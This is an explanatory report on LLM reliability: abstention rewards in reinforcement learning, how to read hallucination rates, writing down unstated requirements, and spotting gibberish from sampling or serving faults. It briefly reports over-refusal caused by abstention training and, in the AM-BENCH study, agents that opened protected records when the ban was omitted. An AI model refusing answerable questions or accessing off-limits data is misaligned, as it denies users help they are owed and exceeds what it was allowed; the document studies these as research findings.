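Developers can make abstention part of post-training by changing the reward in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual form. With the reward for a right answer set at 1, it is

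r = 1 if the answer is right, 0 if the model abstains, −λ if the answer is wrong

This is the scoring rule from the previous section, with λ as the cost of a wrong answer, used for training instead of testing.

TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) sets λ at 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% sure. During training, the model produces several outputs for the same question, and those that score above the group's average become more likely. Suppose eight attempts at an obscure birthday produce six wrong dates, which score −1 each, and two abstentions, which score 0. The average is −0.75, so the abstentions become more likely and the wrong dates less likely. Under the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, all eight would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question. If one guess happened to be right,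 the usual reward would reinforce it.

*TIAR* (2026), a later paper on abstention, credits this three-way reward with reducing hallucination rates by 19.1%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining across several models and datasets. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. These results are reasonable evidence that such rewards work, at least for questions with a single answer that a program can check. A long report is harder because the model would have to decide claim by claim what to leave out.

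Training with a fixed penalty also fixes how much risk the model takes. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each value of the penalty λ. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* instead trains one model to follow a stated confidence target, and reports that calibration is competitive and general abilities are largely preserved. Without such training, there is little reason to expect a model to behave very differently when a prompt sets the target at 90% instead of 70%.

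*CalibraRL* (2026), which is about answering from retrieved documents, argues against giving every abstention the same reward. Abstaining is a good choice if the model's other attempts at the question were wrong, but it wastes a chance if most were right. CalibraRL therefore bases the reward on the probability, given those other attempts, that the model's accuracy on the question is below some threshold. For example, if the threshold is 50% and every accuracy is assumed to be equally likely at the outset, one right answer in six attempts makes that probability about 94%, while five right answers make it about 6%. After a single wrong attempt it is only 75%, because one failure is weak evidence.

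Penalties for wrong answers can also be too harsh. If all eight attempts at a question are abstentions, they all earn 0 and none is above average, so nothing pushes the model back towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) covers this kind of collapse and how to repair it. Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, said in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a lighter penalty for "I don't know" during pretraining might have undesirable side effects.

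### How to read a hallucination rate

Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Model B gets 55 right and 45 wrong. B has higher accuracy over all 100 questions, but it makes 4.5 times as many errors.

If abstaining does neither harm nor good, B is the better choice only when the harm from a wrong answer is less than a seventh of the good from a right one (5/35 = 1/7). That may be the case for party game ideas, but it is very unlikely for drug doses.

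OpenAI's models show the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues compare the older o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini would rank first on accuracy alone, with 24% against 22%, but it makes nearly three times as many errors.

A "hallucination rate" can also mislead because its denominator varies. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not right, including partial answers and abstentions. Model A's rate is then 10 out of 50, or 20%, and model B's is 45 out of 45, or 100%, although more than half of B's answers are right. The company also publishes a net score from −100 to 100, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

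| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Share of answers given that are right | Wrong as a share of everything not right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83% | 20% | 40 |
| Model B (invented) | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 100% | 10 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46% | 33% | −4 |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24% | 99% | −51 |

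A test also needs a rule for what counts as an abstention. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a second model to sort replies into answers, abstentions and claims that the question is unanswerable. The last group includes such claims even when the question has an answer. Counting them as honest abstentions would make the model look better than it is, because "there is not enough information to say" can itself be false.

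### Current rates

Different models lead on net score and accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition of its test of factual recall. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply that Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and 22% wrong. By the company's definition, Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is then about 69%. This means that when Fable 5.1 fails to give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of abstaining, not that 69% of its answers are false.

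A low hallucination rate is useful only alongside decent accuracy, since a program that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right. On the previous edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

The best models have improved a great deal in a year. The previous edition had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best reached 13. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on the same edition. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two editions aren't comparable. It also keeps some questions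 private, and across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the results.

Developers publish hallucination rates for their own models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new releases. Aigazine, a news site, gives figures from the card for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI tested on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

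| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The figures in the second column are higher because a response contains many claims. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with seven claims has a 5.5% chance of containing an error. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, so a newer version is not always more reliable.

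GPT-5.2 Thinking had a major error in 5.8% of responses in OpenAI's test and hallucinated in 38.2% of cases in HalluHard, even with search. Neither figure is the model's general hallucination rate, because the tests count errors differently and HalluHard's questions are in fields where details matter and sources are hard to get right. HalluHard's figure is more relevant to a lawyer, and OpenAI's to someone who asks everyday questions.

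Later cards are harder to use for this purpose. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single evaluation, on cases that users had flagged, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) takes the same approach. Flagged cases are useful for checking whether a new model still makes known mistakes. But they are not a random sample of what people ask, so a reviewer can't use a rate measured on them to estimate how many ordinary answers will be wrong.

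A team can get a more relevant rate by taking 100 questions with known answers from its own work and counting how many the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines to answer. The sample is small, but it will distinguish a model like A from one like B.

### Whether abstention makes a model less useful

Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, objects that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful either. *KARL* (2026) says that methods which reward abstention reduce hallucinations but also cause over-refusal, where the model declines questions it could have answered, which lowers its overall accuracy and usefulness.

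Over-refusal is a real drawback, and whether it is acceptable depends on how many wrong answers it prevents for each right answer lost. Model A loses five right answers and avoids 35 wrong ones, which most people would accept. The choice between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 is closer, since Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers per hundred questions and 17 fewer wrong ones. If abstaining does no harm in itself, Fable 5.1 is the better choice for anyone who considers a wrong answer less than about half as bad as a right answer is good.

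When a model abstains, somebody has to find the answer another way. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, model A is still better than model B unless each abstention loses more than 0.75 points. The user can also see which questions A left unanswered, whereas B's 45 errors look just like its 55 right answers, so a reviewer has to check all 100 to find them.

The objection is strongest against a bare "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to also say what is missing. For questions that can't be answered as written, it gives a base reward for abstaining in the required format, and an extra reward if the model's explanation of what is missing matches a reference. For example, asked how long a train takes to travel 300 kilometres, such a model should reply that it needs the speed. Models without this training sometimes invent the missing condition and calculate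 from it. When the model asks for the speed instead, the user has to send one more message but then gets a correct answer.

This kind of training helps only when the missing information is needed to answer the question. The shop asked for an order page without specifying who may see which orders. A model can write a working page without that information, so nothing obvious would prompt a clarifying question.

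## Writing down what the request leaves unsaid

The shop asked for a web page where signed-in customers can search their past orders. An employee given this request would take "their" to mean that customers see only their own orders, and might well ask how many orders there are. A model may do neither, so the person making the request has to work out what it leaves out.

### Why requests are incomplete

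People leave out what they expect the listener to know. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of a phone user who says "Delete old documents to free up space". The user doesn't want to lose a file that has no backup or belongs to a current project, but wouldn't think to say so. Someone who asks an assistant to forward an email thread to a new vendor likewise expects it to remove the internal comments about pricing first. Colleagues can use this shorthand because they know the same things, but a model has only the prompt and whatever it looks up.

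Other requirements are missing because the requester doesn't know they exist. A shop owner who has never managed a database has no reason to suspect that a search can be quick with 100 orders but stall with a million, so asking the owner for "any other requirements" won't uncover this one.

Experts have a different difficulty, because they follow some rules so habitually that they struggle to put them into words. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in optimisation, where a program searches for the best plan that satisfies a set of constraints.

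### A correct answer to the wrong problem

Suppose a hospital asks a language model to write a program that finds the cheapest rota with four nurses on every shift. The program runs and reports that it has found the best rota, but one nurse finishes a night shift at seven in the morning and starts a day shift immediately. The arithmetic is right, but the rota is unusable because nobody wrote down that nurses need rest between shifts, which every ward manager already knows.

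Comparing the program's result with a known correct one can miss this kind of omission. Suppose a delivery van holds 100 parcels and the test data contain 80. A program without the capacity limit loads all 80, as a correct one would, but it also loads all 140 when that many are waiting in December.

In *OptArgus* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues had specialists examine 6,292 optimisation programs and their mathematical formulations, written by 13 language models. For some of the models, up to 31.1% of the outputs that reached the correct best value still misstated the problem. This figure covers every kind of structural error, such as turning "exactly two" into "at most two", so missing constraints alone account for a smaller share. Li and colleagues call all these errors hallucinations, although leaving out a capacity limit is not a false statement.

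Past decisions can reveal rules that experts don't mention. If no old rota has a day shift straight after a night shift, there is probably a reason. Bouscary and colleagues describe a system that infers restrictions from recorded decisions and has a language model turn them into general, readable constraints. The language model also proposes missing constraints itself, and the system uses optimisation to set their numbers and check them. The system repaired 30 of 38 faulty formulations (78.9%). A person writing a request can look for unstated rules in old rotas, complaints and incident reports.

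### Telling a specification failure from a capability failure

When the output lacks something, the reviewer needs to know whether a fuller request can fix the problem (a specification failure) or whether it remains even when the request states the requirement (a capability failure).

A user can tell a specification failure from a capability failure by adding the missing requirement to the original request, changing nothing else, and running it again in a new conversation. If the new output meets the requirement, the original fault was a specification failure. If it doesn't, the added requirement may still be too vague. "Make it secure", for example, leaves nearly everything open and could be replaced with "a customer must never see another customer's order". If the model fails with the specific sentence too, it is a capability failure.

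Each version needs several runs, because the same request can produce different outputs. Suppose the model restricts the orders in none of five runs without the sentence and in all five with it. If the sentence made no difference, five successes in ten runs would all occur in the runs with the sentence only once in 252 times. Two successes without the sentence and three with it would be very weak evidence that it helps.

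*Opt-Verifier* (2026) describes a clear specification failure in which a model formulating a network problem left out the flow-balance constraints, which require that whatever enters a junction also leaves it. The model could still identify the task as a maximum flow problem, a standard textbook type. When the researchers prompted it to formulate that standard problem, it included the missing constraints without being told them. This suggests that people who don't know what they have left out may find it useful to ask the model what standard kind of problem the task resembles and what such problems normally require.

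*OPT-Engine* (2026) describes a failure that looks more like a lack of capability. Adding even simple constraints to standard optimisation problems lowered accuracy substantially, although the constraints were part of the problem. The paper attributes this to models relying on familiar textbook versions and having seen fewer of the variants. Rewriting the request is unlikely to be enough in such cases, but a reviewer can split the task, correct the output by hand or try another model.

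### How much models infer by themselves

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 requests to a phone assistant. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent also has to turn on mono audio, because otherwise each listener gets only half of the sound. It then has to centre the balance, which is set far to one side, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the mono setting changes. The request mentions none of this, but the agent can find it all out by inspecting the phone.

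Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone by working out what each action changed. A file for each scenario listed the available settings and actions, along with rules hidden from the agent. Another model then compared the result with a list of conditions. GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every condition in 48.3% of scenarios. On average it met 72.7% of the conditions in a scenario, so it often did most of the job and missed one thing. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter studied 156 partly successful attempts and found agents that acted without looking around first, turned on a feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

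The researchers made scenarios harder until a model failed, and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the 48.3% doesn't estimate how often assistants fail on ordinary requests. The agents couldn't ask questions, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Using a language model to simulate the phone adds another source of error, although Claude Opus 4.5 gave consistent results 98.6% of the time when the researchers repeated the same actions. The researchers didn't rerun the scenarios with the hidden requirements stated, so the results don't separate specification failures from capability failures. Most of the missed steps in the AirPods example are single settings, which suggests that inferring the steps was harder than carrying them out.

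*π-BENCH* (2026) measures the two abilities separately over longer work. It has 100 tasks for five simulated users, among them a pharmacist and a law trainee, who each work with an agent over 20 sessions. Each task has about five hidden intentions, such as a file-naming rule agreed in an earlier session. The agent gets credit for an intention if it acts on it unprompted or asks a question that brings it out. Otherwise the simulated user eventually states it. The proactivity score is

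proactivity = (intentions acted on + intentions asked about) / all intentions

A separate completeness score is the share of checks that the finished work passes. Across nine models, proactivity ranged from 43.1% to 67.0% and completeness from 52.1% to 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest proactivity (43.1%), but its completeness of 61.6% was near the middle of the range. It could do the work once the user had spelled out what they wanted, which is the pattern of a specification failure. Seed2.0 Pro was better than Kimi K2.5 at discovering what the user wanted (58.4%) but the worst of the nine at carrying it out (52.1%).

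The gap between completeness and proactivity was widest in legal handovers, where agents scored 84.1% and 38.1% respectively. They could usually draft the document, but left it to the user to point out missing materials and obstacles. The simulated user also raises the completeness scores, because it knows every hidden intention and always supplies it in the end. A shop owner who has never heard of slow database searches can't do that. GPT-5.4 played the users, graded the open-ended work and was also one of the models tested, so its first place on proactivity should be treated with some caution, even though expert audits disagreed with fewer than 4% of the judgements.

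### Missing goals and missing constraints

How a model responds to a gap in the request depends on what is missing. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete. Each of the other six either was ambiguous or left out key information about the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (which includes the files and tools it needs) or the constraints (what it may and may not do). Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for 20,160 runs in all.

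With the complete request, agents finished the work in 77.0% of runs, kept to the constraints in 98.7%, and did both in 76.5%. The results for the incomplete requests were very different.

| Gap in the request | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
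| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Users soon notice when a request is missing its goal, because the agent has little to deliver. In one task, the full request was to count the lines in a file, and the version without a goal gave only the file's location. When a constraint is missing, the agent finishes as often as it does with the full request and almost never asks about the gap, so the user receives work that looks complete. The order page that leaks other customers' orders is an example.

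These are mostly specification failures, since the same agents kept to the same constraints in 98.7% of runs when the request stated them. But the 0.0% overstates the effect of merely forgetting a rule. In Huang and colleagues' example scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent to open certain protected records. The other version omits the ban and also tells the agent to use any validation material that seems useful, which points it towards those records.

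The agents' questions went unanswered, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked something, they substituted the same system's average result on the complete request. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. The second gain was small because agents asked in only 4.9% of those runs. The matching complete requests succeeded 64.8% of the time, which gives 0.049 × 0.648 ≈ 0.032.

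How often agents asked questions depended as much on the harness as on the model. Agents running in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A user whose assistant never asks questions may get a different result from the same model in another harness.

Huang and colleagues advise users to state the constraints first, then the expected result, and then the inputs. The advice follows from their results, but they didn't test whether people who use it get better work.

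### Drawing up the list

A fixed set of questions helps because rereading a request doesn't show people what they forgot to include. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, compared two ways for a model to interview someone who wants a website. In free conversation, models tend to miss implicit requirements and repeat themselves. Their system instead works from a tree of topics extracted from earlier website descriptions. For example, "interaction" includes "search", which includes filtering options and sorting rules. Across 101 website scenarios, the system scored up to 33% higher than earlier methods on the measure of implicit requirements uncovered. Its weakness is that the tree is likely to omit any topic the earlier descriptions didn't cover.

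A person can get some of the same benefit from five questions:

1. Who will use the result, and who must not?
2. What data will it handle, including the awkward cases?
3. How much data and how many users will there be, now and later?
4. Which laws, contracts or house rules apply?
5. What should happen when something fails?

The next step is to turn each answer into a sentence that someone could check. "The page must respect privacy" is hard to check because two reviewers could disagree about whether a given page does. A good sentence describes an action and its result, so anyone who performs the action can see whether the page passes. For the order page, the list might look like this.

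| Question | The shop's answer | Sentence for the request |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers who don't know one another | Customer A never sees customer B's order, either in search results or by entering the order's web address. |
| Data | Names and products with accents and apostrophes; discontinued products | Searches for "café" and "O'Brien" work, and a past order stays searchable after the shop stops selling the product. |
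| Volume | 100 orders now, perhaps a million later | With a million orders on file and 50 customers searching at once, 95 of 100 searches finish within one second. |
| Rules | The shop erases some orders at customers' request and keeps personal details out of its logs | An erased order doesn't appear in any search, and the logs contain no names or search terms. |
| Failure | The database is sometimes unavailable | If the database doesn't respond, the page says that search is unavailable, not that there are no orders. |

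The owner can give the third answer without knowing how databases work. They only need to know how much they hope the shop will grow, and the model or a developer can work out what that means for the design. The last sentence prevents the small falsehood of showing customers "no orders found" when the page couldn't search.

The reviewer can also use the sentences to decide what to test. Searching for a lamp from one test account did not reveal the leak. To check the first sentence, the reviewer creates two accounts, places an order with each and tries to find one account's order from the other. To check the sentence about volume, the reviewer runs a load test with a million invented orders.

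### What to state, what to ask and what to assume

A requirement belongs in the request if the requester knows what it is and a mistake would be harmful or hard to notice. The requirements in all five rows of the table meet both conditions.

A request can leave open questions that the requester hasn't thought about yet, such as whether staff may search on a customer's behalf, or whether an order placed without an account belongs to whoever later registers with the same email address. A wrong guess about either could expose an order to the wrong person. Because agents seldom ask about constraints, the request should say what to ask about: "Before you write any code, ask me about anything that affects who can see an order."

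The model can fill in details that are easy to see and change, such as the page layout or whether the newest order comes first. It should list these assumptions with its output so that the reviewer can correct them without having to find them first.

A rough calculation helps with cases in between. Let *p* be the probability that the model's guess is wrong, *R* the cost of a wrong guess and *q* the cost of answering a question. A question is worth asking if

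p × R > q

Suppose getting an answer takes two minutes. If a wrong guess about orders placed without an account would take three hours to repair, asking saves time on average when the guess has more than a 1.1% chance of being wrong (2/180). For a wrong guess about the sort order, which takes five minutes to fix, the chance has to be above 40% (2/5). *R* should also include the harm done before anyone notices the mistake, which for a leak may be far larger than the repair.

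### What longer requests and more questions cost

One possible response to all this is to attach a long quality specification to every request. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (Pereira, 2026) tested something close to that. GPT-5.4 wrote 164 small Python functions with one of three kinds of quality requirement: a single line, a detailed paragraph based on ISO/IEC 25010, or the same details in JSON, a structured data format. ISO/IEC 25010 is an international standard that lists qualities of good software, such as reliability and maintainability. The requirements concerned performance, error handling, readability and "code smells" (signs of poor design). Each version had ten wordings.

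The more detailed requests made the code somewhat tidier but didn't reliably make it more correct. In the performance condition, a style checker flagged 0.69 issues per ten lines when the request was a paragraph and 0.88 when it was a single line. Requests in prose and JSON produced about equally correct code, so there is little reason to learn a special format.

Pereira reports, only as background, that the checker flagged 1.85 issues per ten lines when the request included no quality requirement. Adding a one-line request for readable code reduced this to 0.60, and the detailed paragraph reduced it only to 0.55, so nearly all the benefit on this measure came from mentioning readability at all.

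The detailed paragraph on error handling lowered the share of functions that passed an extended set of tests from 81.0% to 76.0%. The code contained more statements for catching and reporting errors, and Pereira thinks these probably caused failures on tests that require an exact output. A function that rejects invalid input may be safer in practice and still fail such a test, so the drop doesn't prove that the code was worse. The experiment covers only one model and very small functions, and it can't show whether stated requirements improve security or behaviour under load.

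Other results suggest that each added requirement lowers accuracy. Pereira cites an earlier benchmark, RobuNFR, in which adding a quality requirement lowered the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by up to 39%. In *OPT-Engine*, more complicated wording barely affected accuracy when the underlying problem stayed the same, while extra constraints lowered it. The number of conditions to satisfy therefore seems to matter more than the length of the text. It makes sense to include a requirement only if the reviewer would reject or repair output that broke it, which covers the leak but usually not a preference about variable names.

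Every question interrupts somebody, and an agent working overnight may wait hours for a reply. In *π-BENCH*, the models that needed more turns of conversation tended to have lower proactivity scores, and Kimi K2.5 took the most turns. Users spent many of those turns supplying information that the agent had neither inferred nor asked for. A few specific questions at the start are less disruptive than that.

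Keeping the answers for the next task means the user doesn't have to write them out or be asked for them again. When the *π-BENCH* researchers removed the earlier sessions on which a later task depended, proactivity fell by 9.5 points on average and completeness by only 2.5. The agents still did most of the work, but the users had to repeat themselves. The shop could keep its list in a file and attach it when it asks for an invoice page, since the rules about strangers' orders and erased records apply there too. Somebody has to keep the file up to date, because a model given "100 orders now" two years later will treat the figure as current.

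## Recognising and discarding gibberish

It makes sense to remove gibberish before any other check, because nobody can test an order page against the shop's requirements if its code doesn't parse. Removing gibberish usually takes seconds, far less time than finding a plausible error, and a program can do most of it. The cause of the gibberish still matters because it determines whether a second attempt is likely to go better.

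### Drawing from the tail

A model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, even tokens that make no sense at that point. After "The cat sat on the", "mat" and "floor" get high probabilities, while "parliament" and a fragment of Finnish get tiny ones. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) calls these improbable tokens the "unreliable tail". There are tens of thousands of them, and their combined probability is higher than it should be.

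Small shares add up over a long answer. Suppose unlikely tokens hold 0.5% of the probability at each step, and the program draws from the full distribution. It avoids them with a probability of 0.995 at one step and 0.995^500 over 500 steps, so the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92

The chance is 39% for an answer of 100 tokens. Some of these draws are harmless, because an unlikely token may just be an unusual word. But the model predicts each token from the text before it, so one nonsensical token can lead to more.

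Programs commonly prevent this by cutting off the tail before they draw. In nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, the program ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen value *p*. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) gives the rule for a token *y*, where S_p is the set of tokens kept:

P_p(y) = P(y) / (total probability of S_p) if y is in S_p, and 0 otherwise

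Suppose "mat" has a probability of 0.50, "floor" 0.25, "sofa" 0.15 and "roof" 0.06, while thousands of other tokens, including "parliament", share the remaining 0.04. With *p* at 0.95, the program keeps the four named words, which total 0.96. The new probability of "mat" is 0.50/0.96 ≈ 0.52, and "parliament" can no longer appear.

An older method, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of tokens. If the program always keeps 40, it will keep many bad ones after "The capital of France is" and drop many good ones after "My favourite film is". The nucleus varies in size with the context, typically from one to a thousand tokens.

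In the 0.5% example, setting *p* at 0.99 removes the whole tail, but setting it at 0.999 leaves about four-fifths of it. The chance of a bad draw then falls only from 92% to 87%. Both values are in use, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). A good current model probably has a tail much smaller than 0.5%, because its answers at 0.999 contain far less nonsense than a tail of that size would produce.

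*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves why a cut-off works. If a model never overstates a token's probability by more than 0.001, any token it gives a probability above 0.001 must have some real chance of coming next. A suitable threshold can therefore guarantee that every token the program draws is a possible continuation, but not that the resulting sentence is true.

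### Why cutting too much causes loops

A program that always picks the most likely token will never pick a strange word, but it can get stuck repeating itself. Once a sentence has appeared twice, the text contains a pattern that makes a third copy more likely, and each further copy strengthens the pattern.

Suppose a model has repeated a 20-token sentence and now gives each token of the next copy a probability of 0.98. If the program draws from the full distribution, its chance of leaving the loop during that copy is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Nucleus sampling with *p* at 0.95 keeps only the repeated token at every step, so the chance is zero. If the loop continues until each token's probability reaches 0.999, the chance of escape is only about 2% per copy, even with the full distribution.

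People regularly use words to which a model assigns a low probability. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* compares human writing with the output of beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence as a whole, and finds that a model assigns much lower probabilities to the human writing. Beam search works better for translation, where the source text limits the choice of words, than for stories.

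Some programs offer a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that are already in the text. It can stop the output from repeating endlessly, but in code it also penalises variable names and brackets that have to recur.

### Tokens the model barely learned

Developers fix the vocabulary before training, often by counting which strings are common in a sample of text. Suppose the sample includes a forum where one person posted thousands of times, so that their username becomes a single token. If the training text leaves out that forum, the numbers that represent the token stay close to their random starting values. When a user pastes the username into a prompt, the reply may be unrelated or meaningless.

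Cutting off the tail doesn't help, because the input causes the problem. A retry is likely to fail too unless the user removes the name or spells it differently.

### Faults in the serving software

The software that runs a model can corrupt its output even when the model and the sampling settings are fine. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to give some users nonsensical answers. ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* reported that the problem seemed to affect GPT-4, and quoted the phrase "keep the line as if AI in the room". OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the incident to an optimisation introduced that day. Part of the calculation gave incorrect results on certain configurations of GPUs, the chips that run the model. The program therefore chose slightly wrong numbers, and because each number stands for a token, it produced a string of unrelated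 words. ChatGPT was back to normal about seven and a half hours after OpenAI started to investigate.

Anthropic's report describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. One, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Excluding low-probability tokens offers little protection against this fault, because it gives the wrong tokens a high probability.

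Another fault had the opposite effect, sometimes dropping the most likely token. It came from an error in a compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions), which affected the fast, approximate method Anthropic's servers used to find the most likely tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the error until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying cause.

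The remaining fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour.

In 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu had a similar problem with its GLM-5 models. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's account, describes garbled text, repetition and rare characters in the output of coding agents. Zhipu's engineers could reproduce the fault only by simulating heavy traffic, and it then appeared in three to five of every 10,000 requests. The main cause was that the servers could reuse the memory holding a request's intermediate results before earlier data transfers had finished.

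Zhipu now stops many broken outputs during generation. Its servers quickly draft several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts or rejects them. A very low acceptance rate indicates garbled text, while a rate above 96% indicates a loop, since repetition is easy to predict.

Providers don't always publish the cause of malformed output. On 14 August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra intermittently returned incomplete or malformed responses for about 11 hours, according to *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), OpenAI's notice as copied by the outage tracker IsDown.

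### Cheap checks

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does it parse? | Missing brackets, broken data files | Well-formed nonsense, and code that works but is insecure |
| Does it compile? | In many languages, also undeclared names and mismatched types | Wrong logic |
| Does it compress suspiciously well? | Loops | Meaningless strings of varied words |
| Is it in the right language and alphabet? | Stray characters, replies in the wrong language | Nonsense in the right language |
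| Why did it stop? | Output that ran into the length limit, as loops often do | Anything that ended normally |

A parser can detect malformed output without any information about what the output is for. *Malformed tool-call JSON (missing '}')*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports that GLM-5 sometimes left out the closing brace when it sent a search request to a tool. The parser rejected the request at once, which is far better than running a search for the wrong thing.

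Some services can block every token that would break a required format, so that the output parses. A successful parse then shows only that the blocking worked. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026), another copy of a provider's notice, reports that some of Anthropic's format-constrained outputs were worse than usual for almost ten hours in April 2026.

The compression check works because compression programs store a repeated passage once and refer back to it. A few thousand characters of ordinary English typically shrink to somewhat under half their size, while a short sentence repeated a hundred times shrinks to a few per cent. Tables and repetitive code also compress well, so a team should base its threshold on output it has already accepted.

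This check can miss a loop at the end of a long answer. Suppose 4,000 characters of coherent text compress to 45% and the next 1,000 characters are a loop that compresses to 4%. The whole output then compresses to about 37%, which looks unremarkable. Compressing the last 1,000 characters separately exposes the loop.

A program that identifies the language of a whole document will still label it English if it contains one Thai word, so counting characters from unexpected alphabets is a better check. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process after the 2025 faults. A team that handles translations or foreign names will need exceptions to such tests.

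In February 2024, ChatGPT gave some answers that were mostly English words in no sensible order. No check in the table catches this kind of answer, but a person can spot it by reading a few lines from the beginning, middle and end.

### One damaged passage in a sound answer

An answer may look sound apart from one corrupted passage, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of a page of good English. Deleting the greeting doesn't make the rest reliable. The model predicted everything after the greeting from text that included it, and the same fault may have inserted other wrong tokens that are harder to notice, such as "50 mg" in place of "5 mg" in a dosage instruction.

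If the answer is easy to regenerate, the reviewer should discard all of it. If an agent spent an hour on it, the reviewer can keep the text through the last sound paragraph, have the model continue from there, and check the numbers, names and negations in the part they kept. With code, the reviewer has to rerun the functional tests on the whole program after fixing the line that fails to parse, because other errors, such as a "<" that should have been ">", still parse.

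Faults in the software that runs a model can also produce text that looks valid. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 reports of silent errors, which produce no error message, from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid but scored worse on benchmarks. The rest included gibberish, loops and inconsistent output. These shares cover only faults that somebody noticed and reported, so faults that leave the text looking valid are probably more common than 43.8% suggests. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined 929 bugs in such software and found that over 35% caused something other than a crash.

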